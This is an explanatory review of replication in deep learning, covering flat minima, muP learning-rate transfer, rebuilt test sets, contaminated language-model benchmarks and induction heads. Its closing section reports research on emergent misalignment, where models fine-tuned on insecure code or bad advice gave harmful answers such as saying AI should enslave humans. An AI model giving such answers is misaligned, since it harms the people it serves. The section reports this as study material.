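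The size of the accuracy loss fits the sharpness explanation less well. On MNIST, the large-batch minimum was about 170 times sharper than the small-batch one, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the shallow CIFAR-100 network, it was only 9 times sharper, yet accuracy fell by 3.1 points. In preliminary results, three attempts to improve large-batch training, including data augmentation, reduced the accuracy gap but left the minima relatively sharp, which suggests that sharpness was not the whole cause.

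Batch size also changes how often the weights are updated. With 50,000 training images, a network gets about 195 updates per epoch with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes longer training as the remedy. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes work that traced the lower accuracy of large-batch training to the smaller number of updates and eliminated the gap by adjusting that number. The survey also reports training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, after raising the learning rate in proportion to batch size and adding warmup.

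### Changing sharpness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* how to change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions. Their method works for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the predictions stay the same if one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive number and the next layer's are divided by it.

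A network with two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x)

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the right answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive weights, the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. At such a minimum, the matrix of second derivatives is

[ w₂²  1 ]
[ 1  w₁² ]

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 with weights (1, 1), 100.01 with weights (10, 0.1), and about a million with weights (1,000, 0.001). All three networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well.

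The difference still affects optimization. At a learning rate of 0.1, the 2/η limit on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Sharpness can therefore affect where training ends without determining how well the resulting function generalizes.

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs, provided the second derivatives of the loss at that minimum are not all zero. This rules out the claim that sharpness by itself determines generalization. But ordinary training doesn't rescale weights this way, so flatness and generalization could still be correlated in the networks that training produces.

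A fair test of this requires a measure that rescaling can't change. One such measure is adaptive sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. If both weights in the example grow by 1%, their product rises from 1 to 1.0201 and the loss rises by 0.0002, whether they start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). If both grow by a fixed 0.01 instead, the loss rises by 0.0002 from (1, 1) and by 0.005 from (10, 0.1), about 25 times as much.

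### Correlations across thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 generalization measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set used three values for each of seven hyperparameters, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Each network was trained on CIFAR-10 until its training loss was about 0.01, so differences in how well the networks fitted the training data could explain little of the difference in how well they generalized.

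Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher sharpness also has the larger gap between training and test accuracy, minus the share in which it doesn't. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

A measure can get a good overall score for a poor reason. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which detected only a network's depth, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in one hyperparameter at a time:

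| Hyperparameter that differs | Worst-case sharpness | Version scaled to weight size |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The depth-only measure averages just 0.11 on this test. Sharpness measures did best of all those compared, and scaling them to the size of the weights removed the one reversal, for dropout. This is good evidence of a correlation in small convolutional networks trained on small images. (A repeat on photographs of house numbers gave similar results.)

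The correlation did not extend to larger and more modern networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness in three groups of transformers that other teams had trained:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Its correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative, so in some comparisons the flattest networks made the most errors.
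- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, sharpness did not predict accuracy on ImageNet. On sketches and other unusual pictures, the flatter versions consistently did worse.
- Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a language test where error ranged from 45% to 95%.

Many of these networks had not fitted their training data as closely as Jiang and colleagues' had, so the group also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks did generalize better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

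A likely reason is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Higher rates generally lead to flatter minima and tend to help a ResNet trained from random weights, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In a pretrained model such as CLIP, a high rate overwrites useful features, so flatter versions do worse on unfamiliar pictures. The sign of the correlation between flatness and accuracy would then depend on whether a high learning rate helps.

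A better definition of sharpness is unlikely to fix this for every task, because the right measure depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues worked out a simple model in which average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better sign if nearly all do.

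Training methods that deliberately seek flat minima often improve test accuracy. Unlike the correlation studies, these methods intervene on flatness, but they may change other things too. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalization in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalized badly, and so did the networks these methods found. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also generalized badly, but the methods still found ones that generalized well. Flatness alone can't explain that success, so the benefit of these methods is poor evidence that flatness causes generalization.

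### Why wider networks need lower learning rates

Tuning the learning rate means training a network many times, which takes too much compute for a very large one. Engineers would like to tune a narrow network and use the result on a wide one. The same learning rate usually doesn't work well for both, but the maximal update parameterization (μP) gives a rule for converting it.

The rule comes from adding up a layer's inputs. Each output is a sum of C products, one for each input, where C is the width:

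1. At the start, the weights are random, so the products have random signs and partly cancel. Their sum grows as √C. To keep outputs the same size at every width, the initial weights have to shrink as 1/√C.
2. One step of Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η. These changes depend on the inputs, so μP assumes that their effects mostly add up instead of cancelling. The output then changes by about ηC.
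3. To keep that change the same at every width, η has to shrink as 1/C.

Making a network m times wider therefore means dividing the learning rate by m. If 0.004 is the best rate at a width of 128, μP gives 0.00025 at a width of 2,048. (The full recipe also adjusts the output layer and attention. Everett and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the learning rate layer by layer works equally well or better.)

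*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly documented language models have used versions of μP. Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but the paper also cites four studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested learning rate transfer directly. In all four, learning rates transferred well only when the researchers combined μP with a particular form of weight decay.

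In the standard form of weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so when μP lowers η, it also weakens the decay. In the independent form, the decay doesn't depend on η. Multiplying λ by m whenever μP divides η by m gives the same result with the standard form. Kosson and colleagues confirmed the difference with Llama-style networks of up to about a billion weights. The best learning rate transferred well with independent decay, poorly with standard decay, and somewhere in between with no decay.

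### How weight decay cancels the rule

This finding is awkward for the theory, because independent decay eventually undoes the change that μP makes. What matters for a layer is the size of each update relative to its weights. Decay shrinks the weights and updates make them grow, until the two balance. If w is the typical size of a weight, one step of decay lowers w² by about 2ηλw², and an update of size η in an unrelated direction raises it by η². Setting these equal gives

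w² = η/(2λ), so the relative update is η/w = √(2ηλ)

Late in training, then, only the product of η and λ matters. Applying this to the example, with λ = 0.1 in the narrow network, gives:

| Width and method | η | λ | Relative update at the start | Relative update later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 2,048, μP with standard decay | 0.00025 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 2,048, μP with independent decay | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
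| 2,048, without μP | 0.004 | 0.1 | 18% | 2.8% |

(These figures assume a constant learning rate and uncorrelated steps, so real runs will differ.)

μP theory requires the wide network's relative updates to stay at a quarter of the narrow network's throughout training. Standard weight decay keeps them there, but the learning rate transfers badly from the narrow network to the wide one. It transfers well with independent weight decay, which lets the wide network's relative updates return to the narrow network's level.

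Kosson and colleagues traced the problem to step 2 of the derivation. They measured how strongly updates and weights align with a layer's inputs. Under μP's assumptions, the ratio of the two alignments should grow as √C. In the Llama networks, the ratio depended on width at first but quickly fell to about 1 at every width.

The reason is probably the batch size. An update affects an example through that example's own gradient and through the gradients of all the other examples, which interfere. If the gradients are uncorrelated, the interference from a batch of B tokens is about √(B/C) times as strong as the example's own contribution, where C is the width. These runs used 1,048,576 tokens per batch, so at a width of 2,048 the interference would be about 23 times as strong. The theory's assumption suits batches that are small compared with the width. It holds briefly at the start of training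 because different examples then have similar gradients, which add up.

### Replacing the rule with warmup

μP still affects the start of training, even if independent decay later cancels it. The last two rows of the table end at the same level, but μP starts 16 times lower. A learning-rate warmup has the same effect, so Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and tried to replace it with a stronger warmup.

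The runs already increased the learning rate linearly over the first 10% of training. With this warmup extended to 50%, the best rate still transferred poorly. Multiplying the rate by an extra factor that grew exponentially from 1/m to 1 made learning rates transfer well without μP's rule, although very high rates were somewhat less stable and the length of the warmup could need tuning.

So learning-rate transfer can hold without the rule that was supposed to produce it. But the theory was right about the start of training, and engineers who use μP with independent weight decay have no reason to stop. Kosson and colleagues recommend the combination as a practical way to get the warmup. Simon and colleagues count μP among the theories that separate a hyperparameter from the rest of training, but the evidence here suggests the separation is incomplete, because the right learning-rate rule depends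 on weight decay, batch size and how far training has gone.

The argument needs testing elsewhere, because the experiments used only AdamW and mostly one kind of language model. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, independent decay again gave much better transfer than standard decay, but the extra warmup was unnecessary. The link between steady relative changes and a steady best learning rate is also an unproved heuristic. Wang and Aitchison, one of the teams that found independent decay necessary, explain the need for it differently. They treat the final weights as an average over recent updates and argue that the length of that average should stay the same at every size.

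### Which effects outlasted their explanations

Batch normalization speeds up training even when layer inputs are unstable, and learning rates transfer even after μP's assumptions fail. Both are effects of changing a network, so anyone can check them by making the same change. The link between flatness and generalization was a correlation between two properties of trained networks, so it depends on which networks a researcher compares. It is well supported for small convolutional networks that differ in learning rate or batch size, but "flatter minima generalize better" is false as a general rule.

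## What happens when a test set is collected again

Most of the image experiments described so far measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Researchers have used the same test pictures for years to decide which networks and settings to keep, so some of the reported progress might apply only to those pictures. Checking this requires collecting new pictures the same way as the originals and running the existing networks on them.

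Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the networks ranked in almost the same order as before. Later work changed the interpretation of the drop much more than that of the ranking.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

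CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by keyword. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 picture and took new pictures from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates by following the original instructions, and another rejected the unclear ones. The team then removed near-copies of existing pictures and kept 2,000.

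For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded 208,145 pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied almost all of the original validation set. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures, which included some of the originals for comparison, and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had a similar distribution to those of the originals. These 10,000 pictures form ImageNetV2. The researchers did not run any networks on either new test set until that set was finished.

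### Lower scores in the same order

The group evaluated 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. In each case the new accuracies lay close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The best CIFAR-10 network stayed first. The four best ImageNet networks changed places, but their new accuracies were all between 72.1% and 72.2%, a smaller gap than different seeds can produce. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the CIFAR-10 study, found drops of 4 to 10 points, with smaller drops for more recent networks.

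Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the straight line. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

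Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. On this scale, accuracy on either test set is a straight-line function of skill, so the two accuracies are also related by a straight line. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every network's accuracy should drop by the same amount on the probit scale.

The last column below applies the probit to their published accuracies and isn't in their paper.

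| Data and model | Original | New | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

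In percentage points, the best CIFAR-10 network looks four times as robust as the random-feature model. In probits they dropped equally.

### Why accuracy fell

Chance can't explain the drop, because a test set of 10,000 pictures gives an error of at most about one point. Three other explanations make different predictions:

- If researchers overfitted to the old test set, the later and more heavily tuned networks should gain less on the new pictures than on the old ones.
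- If the new pictures are harder, choosing easier ones from the same pool should restore the accuracy.
- If a faulty selection step made them harder, fresh annotators should agree less about the new pictures than about the originals.

Both lines have a slope above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against overfitting, but among accurate networks, uniformly harder pictures would also produce a slope above 1, because a network at 98% has few borderline pictures to get wrong. Comparing probits is a fairer test, and it shows no growing loss on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the best network lost 0.05 probits more than AlexNet, or about 1.5 points of accuracy, but more varied pictures could have the same effect. So any overfitting that grew as networks improved was small. Recht and colleagues acknowledge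 that overfitting could also have lowered every network's score by about the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

The prediction about easier pictures was correct. The group drew three test sets of correctly labelled pictures from the same pool. Average ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original selection frequencies, and by 3.2 points on the set limited to pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of the ten most often selected pictures in each class.

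The researchers could not identify what made the new CIFAR-10 pictures harder. Near-copies of training pictures in the old test set accounted for less than one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding half of the new pictures to its training data hardly helped. A network trained to tell the old pictures from the new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time. Nine students who labelled the hardest pictures from both sets did about equally well on each, so the new pictures may be harder only for the models.

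### A bias from noisy votes

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why matching the selection frequencies did not make the ImageNet pictures in the two test sets equally easy to recognise. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a picture, and the same estimate implies a different true share for pictures from different sources.

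Suppose there are two kinds of picture. In the long run, 90% of workers select a clear one and 60% select a doubtful one. ImageNet's pictures have already passed one selection, so let 80% of them be clear, compared with 20% of the new Flickr candidates. Now take 1,000 pictures from each source, show each to ten workers, and keep those that get exactly eight votes:

| Source | Clear pictures kept | Doubtful pictures kept | True average selection frequency |
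|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| Flickr candidates | 39 | 97 | 69% |

The two groups look matched because both have a measured frequency of exactly 80%, but most of the Flickr pictures are doubtful ones that reached 80% by chance. Counting the same votes again can't reveal this, but collecting new votes would.

Using more workers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues exactly solved a smoother model in which the selected set is a mixture of pictures distributed like ImageNet's and pictures distributed like the unfiltered pool. With n workers, the unfiltered share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where α and β describe the pool. If both are 2, that share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

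The group then measured the real bias and corrected for it:

1. They collected 40 new votes for every ImageNetV2 picture and for a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for the new pictures and 85.2% for the originals. In the votes used for selection, the new pictures had been slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%.
2. They reweighted the new pictures to match the originals on the 40 votes. The average drop in accuracy fell from 11.7 points to 5.7.
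3. Forty votes are still noisy, so they estimated the remaining bias by leaving out one vote at a time and seeing how the answer changed. This lowered the drop to 4.6 points.
4. As an alternative to step 3, they fitted smooth curves to the true selection frequencies, allowing for the noise in the votes. This gave a drop of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

The new workers needed good records on the site, which may be why they selected more pictures of both kinds. To rule out this difference as the cause, the group also reanalysed the original votes. Matching on five votes per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as the bias account predicts.

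About 70% of the ImageNet drop therefore came from the selection step. The remaining 3.6 points could include overfitting, real differences between the two sets of pictures, or further bias, since the correction doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others. The corrected accuracies still followed a straight line, but its slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so a gain on the original test set no longer came with a clearly larger gain on the new one. This correction can't be applied to CIFAR-10, where two researchers chose the pictures by eye.

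### How far the straight line extends

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same relation under larger changes in the data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They fitted lines to the probits and reported R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains:

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
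| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data hardly ever moved models off the line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, only along it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training fell on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets.

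The line failed on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which networks look for tumours. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The line also failed on CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, where R² was only 0.44.

They had a theory of why the noise broke the line. In a simple model with bell-curve data, the line holds if the new data have the same pattern of variation as the old, up to an overall scale. Independent pixel noise breaks this condition, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. So they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, and R² rose to 0.93. This is good support for the theory, because they had used it to work out which change would restore the line.

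### When better scores predict worse ones

On some data, networks that do better on the original test set do worse on the new one. Suppose the cows in the original pictures stand on grass and the sheep on sand, and the new pictures swap the backgrounds. The more a network relies on the background, the better it does on the original pictures and the worse it does on the new ones.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. For Camelyon17, they took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. The differences on the original hospitals were small, but a training method that pushes classifiers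 to rely on different features widened them and made the pattern obvious.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed it. When they kept only the versions trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines merged into a vertical band, where original accuracy was similar but new accuracy varied widely. Because the lines fall, anyone who chooses the stopping point by original accuracy would tend to pick the wrong version for the new hospital.

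*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features as another cause of a negative correlation. So accuracy on the original test set is a very good guide to accuracy on a rebuilt one, but its relation to accuracy on data from a new hospital or a new camera has to be measured.

### Rebuilt tests for language models

Language models can overfit to a test more directly, because its questions may appear in their training text. Zhang, Da and colleagues modelled their study on Recht and colleagues' and rebuilt GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems, of which 1,205 passed the checks. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Annotators who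 tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new questions. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the strongest models of the time lost little or none. Models that gave the old questions a higher probability tended to lose more (r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorized them. On ImageNet, networks with similar original scores lost similar amounts, so their ranking stayed the same. On this test, a model from an overfitted family can fall behind one that scored several points lower on the old questions. Large differences between models should remain, since even the overfitted models solved many of the new questions. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

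Several papers from 2026 compare model rankings on related tests, which is a looser check than a rebuild. The order holds well when the tests are close:

- *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds consistent rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it, but not on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test. Those two rankings largely agreed once every model had received similar preparation for each test.
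- *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models that turn text into vectors on a synthetic library-cataloguing test and two natural collections. The synthetic test gives a similar order to both, though the two natural collections agree more closely with each other (correlation 0.958).
- *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares 29 models on exams written in a local language and on translated MMLU questions. For the three closest exams, Kendall's τ is between 0.87 and 0.89, so about 94% of pairs of models keep their order. Agreement is weakest for a test of facts about Sweden.

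Models' ranking on a test is a poor guide to their ranking on more distant tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense tests and the practical tasks those tests might predict, and that few of the top three stayed in the top three.

The ranking result therefore also holds for language models when the tests are closely matched, though less precisely among models with similar scores. *Gold vs. Translation* points out that strong models do well on most tests, so even tests with highly correlated rankings can measure different abilities.

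## Which findings about language model behaviour repeat

Two claims about what language models learn to do, and which parts of the network do it, have been retested enough to judge. One concerns induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. The other concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

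Both claims combine a behaviour, something inside the network that accompanies it, and a proposed cause. In each case, the behaviour has repeated more reliably than the evidence for the proposed cause.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

Attention heads move information between positions in a text. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, then copies a weighted mix of information from them to that token's position.

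Suppose a text begins "Ada Byron opened the letter. Ada", with each word as one token. Two heads can together predict "Byron" as the next word:

1. In an early layer, a head at every position copies the identity of the token just before it. The position of "Byron" now also carries the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a head at the final "Ada" looks for an earlier position that follows an "Ada". It finds "Byron" and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

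The head in step 2 is the induction head. Since it needs the result of step 1, an ordinary transformer must have at least two layers to form one.

The same rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with meaningless sequences that no model could have memorized. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper, the input is a sequence of N = 1,000 tokens followed by the same sequence again. Each head's induction score is

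I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j. With the shorter input A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and the formula picks out its attention to position 2, which holds B. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 repeated tokens scores below 0.001. The score depends only on what the head does, so it stays meaningful whatever theory of these heads turns out to be right.

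### When the heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in the same input, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final value was similar across model sizes. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the loss curve had a small bump there. In the one-layer model, no induction heads formed and in-context learning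 hardly developed.

Both changes could have a common cause. At that point, models might learn to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The timing is also less precise in the large models, for which the group had only 15 checkpoints. Later mechanisms may be needed to keep the gain steady at 0.4, because predictions at the 50th token keep improving.

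To test the cause, the group changed the architecture so that one head could do the whole job. A head finds matches by comparing vectors called keys, one for each position. In the altered models, each key could include part of the previous position's key:

new key = s × (key at position j) + (1 − s) × (key at position j − 1)

Training sets s between 0 and 1. This supplies the information from step 1 without a separate head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The change made less difference to large models.

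The best evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling part of a trained network. In small models built only from attention layers, disabling the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. It also greatly reduced in-context learning in small models with ordinary feed-forward layers, although these layers interact with attention, which makes it harder to say how much each contributes. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they described their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

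### Does the circuit recur, and how much does it explain?

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to these training runs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form more slowly when the context is longer. It also describes work by Chan and colleagues in which in-context learning depended on how strongly repeated items cluster in the data. Clustering shortens the distance between repeats, so it may act like a shorter context.

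The 34 models give good evidence that the heads form across different sizes and architectures, but they don't show how much the timing varies between runs that differ only in random seed. *PolyPythias* is well suited to measuring this because it has ten seeds at each size.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends ablations to somewhat larger models, removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. On artificial sequences, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance. The largest model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence, though predicting patterned artificial sequences is close to the task that defines an induction head.

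The main dispute concerns few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and then a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, and finds that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. Few heads rank near the top on both measures, but function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so removing one type could also remove some of the other. To prevent this, the experimenters removed the strongest function-vector heads outside the top 2% by induction score, and did the reverse for induction heads.

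This contradicts the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in general, but not Olsson and colleagues' measurements. Their score is an average over ordinary text, where copying a name or phrase helps predict many tokens. Translating a new word requires more than copying, so different heads could matter most. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also distinguishes heads that show the copying pattern from heads that a model relies on, by comparing the effect of removing the most induction-like heads with that of removing random ones.

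Ablations can also mislead, because setting an attention head's output to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. A drop in accuracy could partly reflect that disruption. Removing random heads is a useful control, and replacing a head's attention with its average disrupts the network less.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with code that contained security flaws. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a news report on the version published in *Nature*, says the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model also gave misaligned answers, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of questions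 unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers also trained two control models, one on the same requests answered with secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for educational purposes. Neither became misaligned. Because the code in the educational control was the same, its result suggests that the apparent reason for the bad code matters.

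The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% figure is a better guide to how often such a model misbehaves, but both rates are well above the original model's.

### Which models and datasets show it

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an independent repeat with the same dataset and OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with newly written code. They also created datasets of bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on each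 dataset with three seeds. The model became broadly misaligned when trained on bad advice from any one of the areas, but not when trained on correct advice.

Emergent misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, so the effect doesn't require copying bad answers written by another model.

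Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show the effect too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful answers in three areas. Their misalignment rates were:

| Model | Weights | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 21% | 21% | 27% |
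| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 35% | 25% | 27% |

Versions trained on good answers in the same areas never exceeded 0.5%. The experiment used one seed, but the difference appeared in all twelve comparisons.

Insecure code gives much less consistent results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o finding, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each. They scored sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment and measured how much lower the insecure-code version scored. Five models showed a significant drop with at least one seed:

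| Model | Weights | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

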